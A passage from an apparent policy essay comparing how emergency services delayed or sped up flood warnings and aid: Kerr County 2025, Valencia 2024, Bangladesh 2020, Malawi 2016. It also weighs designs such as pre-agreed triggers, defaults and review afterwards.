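People in Kerrville, further downstream, got only 26 minutes' notice from the first phone alert covering their stretch of river. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville at 3:33, about two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage there. But that type of warning doesn't go to phones, so sleeping residents were unlikely to notice it.

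The larger problem was that nobody with authority was awake to use the first warning. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that the county judge, who heads the county government, was away and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with no delegate on watch. The county had a written plan for who should take charge, but officials did not follow parts of it and had never held a full-scale evacuation exercise, according to The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025). In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator was up at midnight watching the storm and opened the emergency centre at 4 a.m.

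Formal authority in Kerr County was therefore clear enough, but officials did not exercise it. There is little evidence that they deliberated slowly, because they hardly deliberated at all before the river rose.

Camp Mystic's leaders also had time. The committees concluded that everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground between 1:14 and about 3:00. The camp's director was awake but began the evacuation only when water reached the guardhouse. Some other people along the river saw the alerts and didn't worry, because floods are common there. The local forecast office labeled all its flash flood warnings severe enough to reach phones, so the label could not help residents tell an exceptional flood from an ordinary one.

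#### What changed by July 2026

Floods returned to the region a year later and killed far fewer people. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports two deaths, one of them in Kerr County. The local river authority had installed six sirens, and it activated three. A new dashboard combined rainfall and river levels for emergency managers, and Kerrville's mayor said this information saved lives. Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country* describes river monitors in the region that send automated notifications to phones.

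The two floods are hard to compare. The 2026 rain fell over several days, often in daylight, and the river upstream rose much less than in 2025. People were also more frightened of floods in 2026. The new equipment probably helped, but the death toll alone can't show how much. Someone also has to plan what happens after the sirens sound. *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that a bill to require minimum training for emergency coordinators failed.

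### Valencia, October 2024

Officials in Valencia deliberated for a long time during the floods of 29 October 2024, which killed more than 220 people in the province. The regional government was responsible for sending alerts through Spain's ES-Alert system, which can message every phone in an area without anyone signing up.

The news aggregator Particle.news summarises the court's timeline in *Judge Says Late Cecopi Cost Lives, Orders Broadcaster Footage* and the history of the draft in *Court Files Show Valencia Drafted Es-Alert at 18:37*. The Cecopi is the region's emergency committee.

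| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Red weather warning (07:36) to the call for a committee meeting (15:00) | 7 h 24 min |
| Call to start of meeting (17:00) | 2 h |
| Start of meeting to draft alert (18:37) | 1 h 37 min |
| Draft to sending (20:11) | 1 h 34 min |

The committee met only after three-quarters of the time between the weather warning and the alert had passed. Not all of that time was wasted, because a red rain warning doesn't show which ravine will overflow or which streets people should leave. But the committee could have met that morning and followed the rivers as they rose.

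The final 94 minutes are harder to defend. Once staff had a draft, they only had to agree on the wording, the area and whether to send it. Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert* reports a technician's testimony that officials began discussing the alert at 18:36 (DANA is the Spanish name for this kind of storm). Particle.news' *Valencia Flood Probe Intensifies After Judge Says Deaths Were Avoidable* reports that the former head of emergencies, also testifying, put the start at about 19:00. Even by his account, the decision took over an hour, and many victims had died before the message went out.

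#### Information that never reached the committee

Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for emergencies, argued that the government didn't have enough information to warn the public. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, rejected this defence, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. The government had some of the information that the committee lacked. Regional staff received a warning that the Poio ravine was overflowing but didn't pass it on. The committee was concentrating on the inland town of Utiel and later on the Forata dam, which officials feared might fail.

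More gauges would not have solved that problem. A rule that every overflow report goes straight to the committee might have.

#### Who had to decide

The judge held that the region already had the powers it needed, though some officials suggested that the national government should have taken over. The Olive Press (2025) cites a Spanish newspaper's report that Pradas waited for the regional president, Carlos Mazón, to arrive and spoke to him privately before the alert went out. Mazón had spent several hours at lunch with a journalist. A year after the flood, the investigation had not established whether his absence delayed the alert, according to Ara Balears (2025).

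Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a court refused to put Mazón on trial because it found no evidence that he had broken the law. That decision concerned criminal liability, so it doesn't settle whether his absence caused delay. The investigating judge's criticisms of Pradas are not a conviction.

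The judge also criticised the alert for telling people to stay at home instead of seeking higher ground. That advice could be dangerous for someone on a ground floor near a ravine. Officials could have written and argued over such messages months earlier, leaving only the place name to fill in.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Humanitarian agencies have tried to move most of the argument to a time before the forecast arrives. A pre-agreed trigger for flood aid has four parts:

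- **Forecast threshold:** for example, at least a 50 percent chance that the river will pass a set level within ten days.
- **Approved action:** what each agency will do, such as sending cash to households on a prepared list.
- **Committed money:** funds that a donor has already promised to release when the forecast reaches the threshold.
- **Stop rule:** when to stand down, for example if a later forecast no longer shows a flood.

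Setting the threshold involves the same calculation as deciding whether to wait. If acting early costs C and acting late costs L, early action is cheaper when the probability of a flood is above C/L. With costs of 3 and 7.5, the threshold is 40 percent. On the same assumptions, agencies that choose 50 percent are in effect treating late action as twice as costly as early action. They should also expect about half of the forecasts at exactly 50 percent to be false alarms, even if the probabilities are perfectly reliable.

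#### Bangladesh, 2020

United Nations agencies used such a plan in July 2020 on the Jamuna, the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. On 4 July, a global forecast reached the first of the plan's two thresholds, and the agencies began to prepare. On 11 July, the national flood centre's shorter-range forecast reached the second, and the UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million. If the river forecast had improved between those dates, the agencies would have stood down and lost only the cost of preparing.

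The World Food Programme then sent about 23,000 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each by mobile phone. Other agencies distributed animal feed, waterproof storage drums and hygiene kits. Agencies could use the seven days between the two thresholds to check lists and suppliers instead of negotiating over whether to help.

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the Centre for Disaster Protection compared households that got the cash with similar ones that missed out, mostly for administrative reasons. The recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were also eating somewhat better and had lost fewer belongings.

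The households weren't assigned at random, so some hidden difference may explain part of the result. The main comparison was between households that got money early and households that got none, so it is good evidence that the cash helped, but weaker evidence that it helped more than the same amount would have a month later.

#### Malawi, 2016

A drought in Malawi shows how a trigger set in advance can miss a disaster. The government had bought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The policy paid out if a computer model, using satellite rainfall data, estimated that a drought had affected enough people. After the 2015–16 season, the model estimated that about 21,000 people had been affected, too few for a payment. The government estimated that more than six million people needed food.

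A review found that the model assumed a slower-growing maize than most farmers had planted, so it assessed rainfall over the wrong period. The agency corrected the assumption and agreed to pay about $8 million. The money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the president declared a disaster.

People found the error, but the contract tied the money to the model, so the payment came too late to be early help. A second trigger based on conditions on the ground, such as food prices or a harvest survey, could have released some of the money sooner. The same safeguard would also suit flood aid, since a forecast can miss a flood that residents can see.

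### Comparing the designs

Services can save time during an emergency in several ways, all of which give something up.

| Design | What staff still have to do at the time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Argue over the rule beforehand | Check whether the threshold has been reached | The use of facts that nobody foresaw |
| Begin with reversible steps | Decide again before the irreversible step | Money and public patience when nothing happens |
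| Set a default for when no one answers | Respond before a time limit if they disagree | Human judgement when staff are unavailable |
| Let software grant help but never refuse it | Review everybody the software didn't approve | Resources that go to people who need them less |
| Review afterwards | Keep an accurate record | Any chance to change this decision |

#### Arguing beforehand

Of these designs, only settling the rule in advance gives residents months to object. It would have suited Valencia's alert, because the officials could have agreed on the wording and the threshold without knowing where the flood would be. But it works only for situations its authors imagined, and it leaves out people who move in later. Malawi's model probably also reflected how people used to farm. Revising the rule regularly reduces that problem, but it reopens the argument each time.

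#### Reversible steps

An operator can often take a cheap step now that makes later action less costly. In the waiting example, suppose that L is 10, so that acting now (3) is cheaper than waiting (4). For 0.5 units, the operator can call in the gate crew, warn people downstream and make a small release, which lowers the cost of acting late from 10 to 6. Preparing and then waiting costs

0.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.9,

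slightly less than acting at once. The saving is small, but the operator also gains time to hear objections before the large release.

Few steps are completely reversible. Even a small release of water cannot be taken back, and people who have evacuated twice unnecessarily may stay the third time. Good partial steps are also hard to choose when the forecasts are doubtful. Wilson and colleagues suggest adapting planning methods that look for choices that do tolerably well in many possible futures, but they say that using these methods for short-term decisions is new.

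#### Defaults

Every system has a default, even if no one chose it carefully. Camp Mystic's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. Campers in several cabins did so, and the instructions came too late. The default was dangerous because it depended on one man reaching every cabin in time.

The county would have had a better default if the alert went out whenever no official answered the forecasters within ten minutes. The forecasters began calling at about 3:39, so the alert would have gone out at around 3:50, at least 50 minutes before the real one and shortly before the first call from the camp. It would still have missed anyone who hadn't signed up or had no phone signal.

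Adding more officials to the call list would help less than it seems, because they tend to sleep at the same time and several may be out of town on a holiday weekend.

When an alert is sent automatically, nobody has a chance to notice a faulty gauge before a whole county is woken. That risk is usually acceptable if people would only have to walk uphill. It is much less acceptable for a release of water that would flood homes, unless holding the water back could destroy the dam, as with the automatic gates at Ross River.

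#### Granting but not refusing

Delay does the most harm when it holds back help, so a service could let software approve help at once and leave every refusal to a person. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a version of this for humanitarian aid. The software ranks households and queues them for human review, but it may not reject anyone. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data, so its value in a real emergency is unknown.

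An ambulance service could let software send an ambulance without approval, but let only a person refer a caller to a nurse line. In Copenhagen, responding to every cardiac arrest alert would have meant sending an estimated 2.7 percent more ambulances with lights and sirens. The service might be able to handle that increase, although the next caller may wait longer.

With a fixed budget, helping one person can mean refusing another. Nowak cites an aid programme in Togo that used phone data to look for the poorest 29 percent of people and missed 53 percent of them. For every 1,000 households, such a programme would give 154 of its 290 places to households outside the poorest group. The software would leave 710 households for human review, including 154 that should have had a place. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 118 hours, and the money would be gone before the review was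 finished. Reviewers could help the missed households only if the programme had held back some of its budget.

#### Reviewing afterwards

Acting first and reviewing later doesn't delay the emergency response, but the review can only help people in later emergencies. The review is also slow. The Inspector General's report on Kerr County came out nine months after the flood, and the legislature's came out after eleven. A Spanish parliamentary inquiry into the Valencia flood was still hearing witnesses in June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

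Reviews depend on records made at the time. In Kerr County, officials and journalists have given different times for the same alert, so it is unclear whether dispatchers took 17 or 38 minutes to send it after approval. An automatic log of when the alert was requested, approved, sent and first delivered would have settled the question the same day.
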